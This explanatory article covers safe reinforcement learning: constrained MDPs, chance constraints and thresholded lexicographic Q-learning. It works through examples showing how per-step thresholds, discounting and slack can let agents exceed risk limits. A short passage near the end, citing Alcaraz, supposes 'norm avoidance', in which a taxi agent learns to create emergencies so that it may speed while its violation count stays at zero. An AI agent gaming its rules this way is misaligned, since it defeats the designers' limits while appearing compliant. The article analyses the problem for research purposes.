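# Thresholded lexicographic, constrained and chance-constrained reinforcement learning

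## Rewards, costs and the ways to bound failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In the standard problem, the agent maximises only this reward, so a car crash matters only as far as it lowers the total. In thresholded lexicographic, constrained and chance-constrained reinforcement learning, the agent still maximises a task reward, but only among behaviours whose cost or probability of failure stays under a fixed bound. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) name robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare as promising fields for safe reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuning of large language models as a newer one.

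The methods differ in what they bound. Wachi and colleagues describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint and remark that researchers have done little to work out how they relate. Given the same options, an agent may stay where it is under one formulation and take a dangerous route on two runs out of seven under another.

### States, policies and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities for moving to each next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns each state either an action (a deterministic policy) or a probability for each action (a randomised policy).

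To compare policies one adds up the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on that a run collects, and takes the average over all the runs the policy could produce:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, E is the expected value, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Many learning algorithms use the Q-value Q(s, a), the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. In an ordinary MDP, an agent that knows the best attainable Q-values can act optimally by taking the action with the highest one in each state, and some deterministic policy is always optimal.

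A second signal, the cost, measures safety by counting unsafe events or adding up their severity. A policy has an expected total cost C(π), calculated like V(π) but with costs in place of rewards, and it also has Q-values for cost. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) give a reason to keep the two signals separate. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if the pressure gets too high. The reward is the plant's yield, and it seems wrong to them to treat an explosion that may kill people as a loss of yield.

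### Failure probability as an expected cost

A failure probability does not look like a sum of costs, but a simple bookkeeping device makes it one. Let a run end when it reaches a failure state, let the agent pay a cost of 1 at that moment, and let every other step cost nothing. The total cost D of a run is then 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not, so that

E[D] = 1 × P(failure) + 0 × P(no failure) = P(failure).

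Geibel and Wysotzki prove this identity by adding a dummy state to the MDP. The agent moves there from a failure state, incurs a cost of 1 on the way and never leaves, so each run incurs the cost at most once. Any algorithm that can estimate expected rewards can therefore estimate failure probabilities, and a bound on the probability of failure becomes a bound on an expected cost.

The identity holds only if the agent pays once and nobody discounts the payment. Suppose instead that each step in an unsafe region costs 1. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality that still holds:

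P(the run ever enters an unsafe state) ≤ E[number of steps in unsafe states]

The expected count can be far larger than the probability of failure. A policy that enters the unsafe region in 1% of runs and stays there for 50 steps has an expected count of 0.5. A limit of 0.03 on the expected count, which guarantees a failure probability of at most 3%, would rule out this policy even though it fails in only 1% of runs. Ruling it out can lose reward but does not reduce safety.

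Discounting leads to the opposite mistake. The discounted risk can never be larger than the true risk, as Geibel and Wysotzki point out, and it can be much smaller. With γ = 0.99, a policy that fails in 8% of runs, always at the hundredth step, has a discounted risk of 0.08 × 0.366, or about 2.9%, so it meets a bound of 3%. Discounting is still attractive because learning is better behaved when reward and risk share one discount factor. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted risk but checking the bound against a second, undiscounted estimate.

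A more recent paper, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bounds the error for runs of T + 1 steps. Its cost function assigns 1 − δ/(T+1) to an unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to a safe one, where δ is the permitted failure probability, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, which keeps the failure probability at or below δ. With discounting, the failure probability may exceed δ by an amount of order δT(1 − γ). A stricter constant prevents this by limiting the expected discounted count of unsafe steps to γᵀδ. For δ = 0.03, γ = 0.99 and T = 100, that limit is about 0.011, compared with about 0.019 under the original constant. The cost condition is still sufficient but not necessary for the probability bound, so the agent may reject policies that satisfy the bound.

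### Two orders and two constraints

Suppose a designer has several objectives, ranked by importance, and a policy has a value on each: V₁ for safety, say, and V₂ for the task. A strict lexicographic order compares policies as a dictionary compares words. Policy π beats policy π′ if

V₁(π) > V₁(π′), or V₁(π) = V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′).

Task performance matters only when choosing between policies that tie exactly on safety. Exact ties are rare when values are real numbers, so in many problems task performance hardly ever affects which policy is chosen.

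The thresholded lexicographic order makes ties common. The designer picks a threshold τ for each objective except the last, and every value at or above the threshold counts as equal to it. With two objectives, π beats π′ if

min(V₁(π), τ) > min(V₁(π′), τ), or these two are equal and V₂(π) > V₂(π′).

With more objectives, the comparison goes down the list in the same way and stops at the first objective whose clipped values differ. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give the general definition and credit Gábor and colleagues with the first learning algorithm for it. The last objective has no threshold because more of it is always better; *gTLO* (2022), a paper on a deep-learning version, formally sets that objective's threshold to plus infinity. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement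 Learning*, clip the Q-values instead, using min(τ, Q(s, a)), and treat τ as the minimum admissible value in each state. The two ways of clipping agree in a problem with one decision.

A threshold is an absolute level. Some authors instead use slack, which is how far an objective may fall below its best attainable value. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, "in 30 minutes" is a threshold and "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is slack. Because slack is relative to the best attainable value, an agent in a bad situation gets a looser safety requirement in absolute terms.

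The constrained MDP (CMDP) does without a ranking. It has one objective and one or more limits on expected total cost:

maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A policy that meets every limit is feasible, and a feasible policy always ranks above an infeasible one. Some papers, such as *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), write the limits as minimum values for "constraint rewards", which is equivalent with the sign reversed.

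The chance constraint, finally, limits a probability. In the form that Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use, the policy must satisfy

P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ.

A chance constraint requires that the total cost of a run exceed the budget d with probability at most δ. Control engineers often use a joint chance constraint, which requires that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during a run be at most δ. This is the special case in which entering an unsafe state costs 1, costs are not discounted, and the budget is 0.

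### One decision under four rules

A delivery robot can take one of two routes or stay at the depot. Route A earns 10 on average and ends in failure 8% of the time. Route B earns 6 on average and fails 1% of the time. Staying at the depot earns nothing and never fails. The owner will accept a failure probability of at most 3%, so if safety is measured as the probability of not failing, the threshold is 0.97.

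| Option | Reward | Failure probability | Safety value | Clipped at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 8% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Route B | 6 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Under the strict order, the robot stays put because its safety value of 1.00 beats 0.99, so the reward of 6 doesn't affect the choice. The owner's 3% doesn't affect it either, because a strict order has no parameter for it.

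The thresholded order eliminates route A, at 0.92. Route B and staying put tie at 0.97, so the reward decides between them and the robot takes B. This answer considers only deterministic policies, the kind that Q-learning methods normally look for.

The CMDP has a better policy, because it allows the robot to choose between routes at random. Route B leaves two percentage points of the permitted risk unused. If the robot takes A with probability p and B otherwise, it fails with probability 0.08p + 0.01(1 − p), which reaches 0.03 at p = 2/7. The expected reward is then 10 × 2/7 + 6 × 5/7, or about 7.14. No other policy within the bound does better. Mixing A with staying put, for example, allows A on three runs in eight and gives an expected reward of 3.75. CMDPs typically require randomisation, though usually only a small amount. Geibel and Wysotzki, citing earlier work by Feinberg and Shwartz,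 report that with one constraint and a common discount factor, there is an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

The chance constraint gives the same 2/7 here. A failure has a cost of 1 and happens at most once, so its probability equals its expected cost.

When randomised policies are allowed, the thresholded order selects the same mixture as the CMDP, with a safety value of exactly 0.97, so it is not inherently more cautious. Tercan and Prabhu point out more generally that the ranking of the thresholds matters only when no policy meets them all, and that otherwise the problem is a CMDP.

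An owner may not want the mixture, because the 3% is an average over the coin toss. On two runs out of seven, the robot takes a route that fails 8% of the time. Lu and colleagues raise the same worry about mixture policies, which draw one of many stored policies at random before each run. The guarantee covers the draw as a whole, so any single stored policy may break the limit badly. Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, adds that randomisation is hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where somebody has to account for each decision. But he also shows that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every large problem.

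### Why not a penalty for each failure?

The obvious shortcut is to leave the standard problem alone and subtract a penalty of P points for every failure. The robot then maximises reward minus P times the failure probability:

- Route A scores 10 − 0.08P.
- Route B scores 6 − 0.01P.
- Staying put scores 0.

The robot takes A if the penalty is below about 57, takes B if it is between about 57 and 600, and stays put if it is above 600. In this problem, a penalty can therefore produce the same choice as the thresholded order, since a penalty of 100, for example, makes the robot take B.

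But the designer needed the table to know that. Suppose route B gets worse and now fails 5% of the time. With the penalty still at 100, A scores 2 and B scores 1, so the robot switches to A and its 8% risk. The thresholded order would keep it at the depot, because both routes exceed the 3% limit. Or suppose the routes stay as they were and all rewards double. A now scores 12 and B scores 11, so the robot takes A. The risk the robot accepts under a fixed penalty depends on the rewards and risks of the available routes, so a designer who does not know the routes cannot express the 3% limit as a single penalty. Geibel and Wysotzki likewise object to large negative rewards because these leave the actual risk unknown.

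Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that machine learning in general should use constraints instead of fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. In their example, a neural network must have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding an acceptable penalty coefficient took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can solve the problem in one. They also worry about accountability, because others can see when someone relaxes a constraint by changing its stated limit, while lowering a penalty coefficient passes for routine tuning. They accept that a penalty may be better for a soft preference, and they concede that a constraint met on training data may fail on new data.

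Searching for the right penalty does not always help, however. Suppose route B earns 1 instead of 6 and the rest of the table is unchanged. The robot takes A for any penalty below 125 and stays put for any penalty above it, so no penalty leads it to B. Yet B is the best deterministic choice within the 3% bound. On a plot of reward against failure probability, B lies below the straight line from staying put to A, and a weighted sum can reach only points on the upper edge of the shape that such lines enclose. Ramirez and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a small problem in which the objective is cos x and the constraint is sin x ≤ ε. Every coefficient yields a solution that either breaks the limit or stays further within it than necessary, at a heavy loss in the objective.

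A fixed penalty cannot single out the mixture of A and B either, but for a different reason. The natural choice is the penalty at which A and B tie, 400/7 or about 57.1, which is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. At that penalty, both routes and every mixture of them score about 5.43, including the policy that always takes A and fails in 8% of runs. An agent that knows the right penalty therefore still cannot tell which mixture to use, which is Szepesvári's argument against folding the constraint into one fixed reward. Lagrangian algorithms instead keep adjusting the penalty during training, which may make the policy oscillate.

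Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace the problem to the axioms of expected utility, the conditions under which a set of preferences amounts to maximising the average of some number. One of them, independence, requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leave the preference between them unchanged. Constrained objectives can violate this. In the robot example, B is preferable to A because A exceeds the 3% bound on failure. Now suppose that in either case the robot stays at the depot with probability 3/4 and takes its route otherwise. The plan with A fails 2% of the time and earns 2.5, while the plan with B earns 1.5. Both are within the bound, so the plan with A is now preferable. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example against continuity, the axiom that rules out sudden jumps in preference. These violations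 can be read as a defect of constraints or as a limit on what a reward can express. The second reading seems more natural for a designer who means "at most 3%" literally, because a hard limit is a sudden jump in preference.

### Mean cost and bad runs

Failure in the robot's case is all or nothing, but many costs come in degrees, such as seconds spent too close to a pedestrian or litres of a spilled chemical. A limit on the expected total of such a cost can allow behaviour that its author did not intend.

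Suppose the limit on expected cost is 25. One policy costs 20 on every run, and another costs nothing on 90% of runs and 200 on the other 10%. Both have a mean cost of 20, so both meet the limit, and a CMDP solver will choose whichever earns more reward. Lu and Yi's main reason for going beyond expected costs is that an expectation does not directly control the probability of rare, high-cost runs. It does bound that probability loosely. If costs are never negative and the mean is at most 25, at most one run in eight can cost 200 or more. That is a weak guarantee for power-grid overloads, one of the applications they have in mind.

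A chance constraint separates the two policies. If the total may exceed 25 in at most 5% of runs, the steady policy passes and the erratic one, which exceeds 25 in 10% of runs, fails. Wachi and colleagues also list a stricter version, the almost-sure constraint, under which the total must stay within the limit with probability 1. For the robot, that would mean staying at the depot. A chance constraint limits how often runs exceed the budget, but not by how much, so a policy whose total reaches a million in one run in twenty-five would pass the 5% test with a mean of 40,000. Where both the frequency and the size of accidents matter, it seems sensible to limit both the probability of exceeding the budget and the mean.

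Another reason expected costs remain the default is that they make the problem easier to solve. The expected total is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so a CMDP with known transition probabilities is a linear program, which standard software solves well. The probability of exceeding a budget, however, depends on the whole course of a run. Lu and Yi explain that the set of feasible policies is then generally not convex, and their method has to track how much of the budget is left.

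Expected-cost limits also average over starting states, so what the agent is allowed to do in one state can depend on how often runs start in another. Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns 1 on the task and −1 on the constrained score, staying on the left earns 0 on both, and staying on the right earns 1 on both. The constrained score must average at least 0. If every run starts on the left, the agent must always stay there. If a quarter of the runs start on the right, their surplus on the constrained score allows the agent to move in a third of the runs that start on the left. Geibel and Wysotzki prevent this by requiring the bound to hold separately for each starting state of interest, but then there may be no single deterministic policy that is best from all of them.

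## Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning

The thresholded order in the delivery-robot example ranks whole policies, but a learning agent has to choose one action at a time. With a single objective, the standard way to learn such choices is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Each time it takes action a in state s, earns reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

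Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over all actions b in the next state. The target comes from the Bellman optimality equation, in which the best value of an action equals its reward plus the discounted best value of the next state.

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning keeps one table for each objective and uses the tables in order of importance to narrow down the available actions. The method is easy to program, but the Bellman equation no longer holds when thresholds are applied, and an agent using the method can exceed its safety bound, ignore its task or never finish.

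### One table per objective

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the idea with a donkey that stands between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may empty the other, and a donkey that tolerates no theft stays in the middle and starves. They compromise by minimising thefts among the policies that let the donkey eat at least a critical amount. Eating is the first objective, with the critical amount as its threshold τ₁, and preventing theft is the second, with no threshold.

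The agent stores a clipped Q-value for every objective i that has a threshold:

Q̂ᵢ(s, a) = min(τᵢ, E[rᵢ + γ max Q̂ᵢ(s′, b)])

To act, it filters the actions in the current state, one objective after another:

- A₀(s) contains every action.
- Aᵢ(s) contains those actions in Aᵢ₋₁(s) that have the highest Q̂ᵢ(s, a).

If any actions reach the threshold, they tie at τᵢ and the filter keeps them all. If none does, the filter keeps the best one and any that tie with it. The agent then uses the last objective to choose among the remaining actions. For the delivery robot, the filter drops route A and the agent uses the task table to pick route B, the same route that the thresholded order gave.

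The same filter restricts the update, so the maximum in the formula for Q̂ᵢ runs only over actions b in Aᵢ₋₁(s′), the actions that the more important objectives allow in the next state. Without this restriction, the update would compute every value in the donkey's theft table as if the donkey guarded both plates for ever afterwards, even though the hunger objective excludes that plan. Gábor and colleagues call the unrestricted update erroneous. The restriction has no effect on the top objective because A₀ contains every action.

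A learning agent cannot compute the expectation in the formula, so it uses the transition it just observed and moves the table entry a fraction α of the way toward the resulting value, as in ordinary Q-learning.

### What the 1998 theorem covers

Gábor and colleagues prove a general theorem about finite decision problems with vector rewards ranked by a fixed order. Under certain conditions on the one-step update, a single policy is best from every state, the Bellman equation gives its values, and an agent that acts greedily on those values is optimal. One condition is that repeated updates converge to a single fixed point. They show that this condition holds for lexicographic orders when the agent can evaluate a policy on each objective independently. Another condition is that the update preserves order, so that adding the same first step to two plans never reverses their ranking.

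Clipping violates this second condition. For example, suppose the first objective has a threshold of 10 and two plans are available from some state. Plan X is worth 9 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and plan Y is worth 8 and 5. Both fall short of 10, so X is better because 9 exceeds 8. If an earlier step leads to this state and earns 3 on the first objective and 0 on the second, the totals on the first objective become 12 and 11. Both clip to 10, so Y is now better because of its higher value on the second objective. The best plan from the earlier state therefore does not contain the best plan from the later one, so an equation that builds long plans from the best shorter ones is not correct in general.

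Under a strict lexicographic order, 12 still beats 11, and the theorem applies. Gábor and colleagues write that the theorem also covers the donkey's problem, but their argument establishes the fixed point without checking order preservation. The theorem therefore seems to support the strict order but not the thresholded one. Tercan and Prabhu likewise hold that the Bellman optimality equation fails for thresholded problems and that the method lacks the guarantees of ordinary Q-learning.

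Clipping also distorts averages. Suppose the threshold is 8 and an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 20 or a state worth 0. Its true value is 10, which meets the threshold, but the table holds 8 instead of 20 for the good state, so the average is 4 and the action fails the test. Gábor and colleagues acknowledge that their recursion gives only a lower bound on a policy's true value and may lose the best solutions. Because it is a lower bound, a fixed policy whose clipped value reaches the threshold does meet it. According to a note on the 2004 revision, a reader found a problem in how the original had turned the constrained problem into an unconstrained one.

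The paper argues that the algorithm converges but does not fully prove it. The top table follows ordinary Q-learning and converges. The set of top-rated actions should then stop changing, which lets the next table converge, and so on down the list. This argument can fail when actions tie, because the learned estimates for two equally good actions approach each other without becoming exactly equal, so the set may keep changing. Skalse and colleagues later addressed this with a version that uses a small tolerance, and proved that it converges.

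The experiments in the 1998 paper do not test thresholds. A program learned tic-tac-toe with winning or drawing as its first objective and finishing quickly as its second. It avoided defeat in 85% of the endings it could reach against a perfect opponent, and in 96% to 100% against opponents that made some or all of their moves at random. A learner with only the first objective avoided defeat in 73% to 76%. Gábor and colleagues attribute the gap to exploration, because the second objective made untried moves look attractive. A single-objective learner with deliberate exploration did about as well as the two-objective program.

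### Unclipped tables and slack

Later versions keep the filter but change what the tables hold. According to *gTLO*, Vamplew and colleagues store ordinary Q-values and clip them only when the agent chooses an action. For each objective, their update takes the maximum over all actions, as though the agent would pursue only that objective from the next step on, so the estimates for the lower objectives are too high. *gTLO* reports that small tables can still work despite this error, but that it is very harmful when one neural network has to learn values for many thresholds at once. Its own update therefore restores the restriction to next actions that meet the thresholds of all higher objectives or, if there are none, to the action the filter would choose.

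For urban driving, Li and Czarnecki also gave up fixed thresholds. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, makes errors everywhere, and with clipping even small errors can make the targets wrong. Suppose the safety threshold is −0.2, where −1 stands for a collision, and γ is 0.99. By their formula, the clipped target for a safe action is too low if the network underestimates the value of a safe next state by more than about 0.002. They add that such a network is not guaranteed to converge to the true values, so a fixed threshold may be wrong from the start. They also warn that even when some policy meets the threshold, the one that passes the filter may not, and it can be "arbitrarily bad".

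Their replacement is a slack δᵢ. An action is acceptable to objective i if

Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ max Qᵢ(s, b) − δᵢ,

where the maximum runs over the actions b that the higher objectives accept. Since the rule compares estimates with one another, an error that shifts all of them equally does no harm. It also comes with a guarantee that the policy's value for that objective stays within δᵢ/(1 − γ) of the best attainable. The division by 1 − γ is there because the agent may use the full slack again at every step. With the slack of 0.2 that they used in training and a γ of 0.99, the permitted loss is 20, while a collision costs 1. For a safety objective such a guarantee is worth very little.

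The agent drove through a simulated junction of a major and a minor road, with up to 32 other vehicles in view. It had four objectives, in order of priority: avoiding impossible lane changes, safety, obeying traffic rules, and comfort and speed. Hand-written rules handled the first and last, and neural networks learned the other two. The safety reward was −1 for a collision or whenever the time to collision was under three seconds and falling. Li and Czarnecki adjusted the safety slack by hand on the training scenarios. They trained each model for up to 30 hours and then tested it on 1,000 random runs.

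| Model | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turns from the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted sum of rewards | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Lexicographic with slack | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| The same, with a separate safety estimate for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The lexicographic agent clearly beat the weighted sum, and changing the weights did not help noticeably. The further drop from 10.9% to 3.6% came from a better network, not from the ordering. On a ring road not used in training, the best model collided in 3.5% of runs. The experiments set no limit on collisions, so none of these figures violates one, but they show that a slack is very different from a limit. A designer who ranks safety near the top and sets its slack to 0.2 cannot tell in advance whether the car will crash in 1% of runs or 11%.

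### The agent does not follow the plan it evaluates

In all these versions, the top objective's update considers every action in the next state. The safety Q-value of an action is therefore the value of taking it and then behaving as safely as possible. But in the next state the agent again accepts every action that meets the threshold and takes the one that is best for the task.

Suppose a run has two stages and its total cost must not exceed 5. At each stage the agent can take a careful action with cost 0 or a profitable one with cost 4. At the first stage the profitable action has a cost value of 4, because the lowest-cost continuation adds nothing. This is below the threshold of 5, so the agent takes it. At the second stage only 1 of the budget remains, but the filter ignores past cost and compares only future cost with the original threshold. The profitable action still has a cost value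 of 4, so the agent takes it again. The total cost is 8, and with ten such stages it would be 40.

Failure probabilities add up in the same way. Let each of ten independent stages offer a perfectly safe option and a profitable one that fails 3% of the time, and let the designer's limit be 3%. At every stage the profitable option followed by safe behaviour has a failure probability of exactly 3%, so it passes. An agent that takes it every time fails with probability

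1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

The designer set a 3% limit on risk, but the overall risk is about 26%, even though every entry in the safety table is correct. More training would not help, because the limit applies separately at each stage to the risk that remains.

### Where the method works and where it fails

Tercan and Prabhu sort problems by the kinds of objectives they contain. An endpoint objective gives rewards only in the states where a run ends, while a path objective also gives them before then. A terminating objective gives the agent an incentive to end the run, for example through a penalty for each step.

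In the best-known success, the threshold applies to an endpoint objective, and a terminating objective ranks below it. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem, a submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid of 11 by 10 squares and looks for treasure. Every move carries a penalty of 1 and the run ends at the first treasure, so the agent has to weigh treasure against time. When treasure has a threshold and time is the open-ended objective, the method finds trade-offs that no weighted sum can reach. Tercan and Prabhu report that Vamplew and colleagues (2011) found it far better than weighted sums when most of the good trade-offs are ones that weighted sums miss, like route B in the modified robot example.

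In the same experiments, weighted sums did better than the method when the objective with the threshold gave rewards along the way, because the method ignores rewards the agent has already received. The same fault let an agent with a budget of 5 spend 8. *gTLO* therefore limits the method to problems of finite length in which the objectives with thresholds give rewards only at the end. The method's success on Deep Sea Treasure may also be limited evidence, because the problem has no randomness. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) shows that the original version is quite basic and does not always represent practical problems.

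Tercan and Prabhu count urban driving as a second success, with an endpoint objective that does not push the agent to finish. The term "endpoint" fits only roughly, because Li and Czarnecki penalize near-collisions in the middle of a run.

They then add a failure of their own, on an ordinary-sounding robotics task in which the agent must reach a goal and, among the ways of reaching it, choose a harmless one. In a small maze, the agent starts two squares from the goal with a penalty tile in between. It can walk over the tile in two steps or, as the designer wants, around it in four. The first objective is to reach the goal, which earns 1, and the second is to avoid the tile.

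With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 1, only the step into the goal meets the threshold. At the start, the step towards the tile has a value of 0.9 and the first step of the detour has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Neither passes, so the filter keeps only the better one, the second objective has no effect, and the agent walks straight over the tile. Without discounting, every action has a value of 1, because the agent could still reach the goal later. All actions then always pass, and an agent that chooses only to avoid penalties can wander among harmless squares without ever reaching the goal.

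Lowering the threshold does not fix the discounted version. At a threshold of 0.72, the detour is acceptable, and the agent chooses it based on the second objective. But in the last square before the goal, bumping into the outer wall and staying put has a value of 0.9, which also meets the threshold. This incurs no penalty, so the agent has no incentive to take the final step. Deep Sea Treasure avoids this problem because its second objective penalizes time.

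Slack fails for a related reason. To allow the detour at the start, the slack must be at least 0.9 − 0.73, or about 0.17. To rule out delays next to the goal, it must be below 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that one slack can meet both conditions only if γ is below about 0.62, but designers normally set γ close to 1.

Even when the second objective pushes the agent towards the goal, a single threshold or slack for all states is too crude. In a longer maze with four rows of penalty tiles, going around any row takes two extra steps, and the sensible policy goes around the two rows with the heavier penalty and crosses the two with the lighter one. A threshold low enough to permit a detour near the start permits every detour near the goal, where all values are higher. A slack has the opposite problem because a delay reduces the discounted value less when the goal is farther away,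 so any slack that permits a detour near the goal also permits all the earlier ones.

The number of objectives seems to matter as well. Tercan and Prabhu tested the method on a tree in which the agent chooses left or right five times and ends at a fruit with six nutritional values. All rewards come at the end, which should suit the method, but it failed to find the fruit that the thresholds required.

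### Random outcomes and noisy estimates

Vamplew's group has studied two more difficulties that randomness causes. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) covers the case where designers care about the average outcome over many runs. When transitions are random, methods in this family may miss the policy with the best average because they choose each action using only the values at the current state.

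Suppose the average cost must be at most 5, and the agent is sent to the town or the country with equal probability. The country has one road, which costs nothing. The town has a fast road that costs 10 and a slow one that costs 2. Always taking the fast road in the town costs 5 on average, which is within the limit. But in the town the filter compares 10 with 5 and rejects the fast road. To accept it, the agent would need the cost of its policy in the country, where it is not. The method is too cautious in this case, so a fixed threshold can err in either direction depending on the problem.

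The other difficulty is noise in the value estimates. In ordinary Q-learning a small error does little harm, because an action that wrongly looks best must be nearly as good as the true best. With a threshold, according to the same paper, a tiny error can make an acceptable action look unacceptable, or the reverse, and the agent may then choose a very different action. Ding's (2022) thesis, *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, which Vamplew helped to supervise, examines this problem for agents with a constant learning rate, whose estimates never converge.

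Suppose the delivery robot learns each route's safety as a running average with α = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.97. Route B is 99% safe. If its estimate is correct and one delivery then fails, the estimate drops to about 0.94 and the robot stays at the depot. Route B now needs 14 successful trips in a row to requalify, but the robot takes it only when exploring. Route A is 92% safe and should never qualify, but 20 successes in a row raise its estimate from 0.92 to above 0.97. The probability that any given 20 trips on A all succeed is about 19%. After such a streak, the robot prefers A because A earns more. A smaller α makes both mistakes rarer but slows learning.

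### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is to compute safety values for the actions the agent will actually take. In the ten-stage example, this would keep the total failure probability at 3%. The risky option, with its 3% chance of failure, is allowed at the last stage. At the ninth stage, taking the risk then and again at the tenth would give a failure probability of 5.9%, so only the safe option is allowed, and the same holds at every earlier stage. But the agent then takes the risk only at the last stage, even if an earlier one offers more reward. If the risky option earns 100 at the first stage and 1 at the last, the agent collects 1, when it could have collected 100 with the same failure probability.

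With this repair, the value estimates may never settle if states can recur. Tercan and Prabhu tried the repair under the name "informed targets". In their maze, with a threshold below 0.9, waiting next to the goal has an acceptable value as long as the agent steps into the goal afterwards. But the agent may then keep waiting, which lowers the value of waiting. Once that value falls below the threshold, the filter excludes waiting, the agent steps into the goal again, and the value recovers, so the cycle repeats. A buffer around the threshold can keep these swings from affecting behaviour, but the resulting policy depends on the initial estimates. A SARSA-style update, which learns from the actions the agent takes during training, also led to constant oscillation.

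Another repair is to make the accumulated cost part of the state. Tercan and Prabhu describe a driver whose employer refunds motorway tolls up to a budget B and who wants the most enjoyable destination that the budget allows. A state consists of the current city and the money left. The reward is the pleasure of the destination if the driver stays within budget, and a penalty proportional to the overspend otherwise. This is an ordinary MDP with a single reward, so the convergence proofs for Q-learning apply. Tercan and Prabhu prove that this reward ranks individual journeys exactly as the thresholded order does. In the two-stage example, the agent would enter the second stage with 1 left and would see that spending another 4 leads to the penalty.

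The repair has several costs:

- The state space grows. A problem with 1,000 states and a budget in 100 units has 101,000 states, and a second budget of the same size brings it to about 10 million.
- Learning can stall. Until the agent has found a way to stay within the budget, every ending brings a penalty and not ending brings zero, so it may learn to avoid finishing.
- With several ranked budgets, the agent must find out how many it can meet together. It can add them one at a time and solve a new problem each time, but an impossible problem is hard to tell from one that is merely slow to learn.

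The proof also compares journeys, not policies with random outcomes. If tolls vary by chance, the agent maximises expected pleasure minus expected penalties, so the size of the penalty determines how often it overspends, and the designer must again guess a penalty coefficient. The repair doesn't help with the ten-stage example either, because an agent that has survived six stages has incurred no cost, however much risk it ran. The state would have to include the remaining risk allowance, which is close to what planners do when they divide a risk budget over time. Tercan and Prabhu mostly abandon Q-values and adjust the policy directly by projecting gradients.

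### Later uses

Researchers have nevertheless continued to build on the method, most safely where its conditions hold. *gTLO* trains a single network for a range of thresholds, drawing a new threshold for each run, so that a user can choose one after training. It is tested on Deep Sea Treasure and on a simulated press that forms steel cups. In the press problem, the agent sets a clamping force five times per cup, and its two objectives are even walls and low material use. All rewards come at the end and every run has exactly five steps, so the agent can't accumulate too much negative reward along the way or delay finishing. The evaluation measures how many of the good trade-offs the network finds, not how often a cup falls below the user's chosen threshold.

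Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, applies lexicographic learning to agents that have to respect social and legal norms. Advisers supervise the learning agent by weighing arguments for and against applying each norm in the current situation. The system includes a rule for choosing actions called δ-lexicographic selection, and the thesis tracks reward and norm violations for lexicographic learners in a simulated taxi.

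Alcaraz also identifies norm avoidance, a problem separate from the thresholds. Norms have exceptions, and an agent may learn to bring about the exception instead of obeying the norm. A taxi that may speed only in an emergency could learn to create emergencies. Its violation count would stay at zero, so it would meet any limit a designer set on that count.

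## Lexicographic reinforcement learning with convergence proofs

Gábor and colleagues' convergence argument had a gap when actions were tied. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) closes it with a small tolerance. The paper's agent uses no thresholds and follows the strict lexicographic order, under which the delivery robot stayed at the depot. That order makes convergence proofs possible, but the designer cannot set a 3% limit.

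### A filter with a tolerance

One of their two families of algorithms works with Q-values. As in thresholded Q-learning, the agent keeps a table for each objective and filters the actions in the current state:

- Δ₀(s) contains every action.
- Δᵢ(s) contains those actions a in Δᵢ₋₁(s) for which Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ max Qᵢ(s, b) − ε.

The maximum runs over the actions b in Δᵢ₋₁(s), and ε is the tolerance. The agent picks at random from the last set, except that with a small, shrinking probability it tries any action. With ε = 0, this is the 1998 algorithm without its thresholds. The filter has the same form as Li and Czarnecki's slack rule for driving, but they used slack to trade one objective against another, while the tolerance here only needs to absorb estimation errors.

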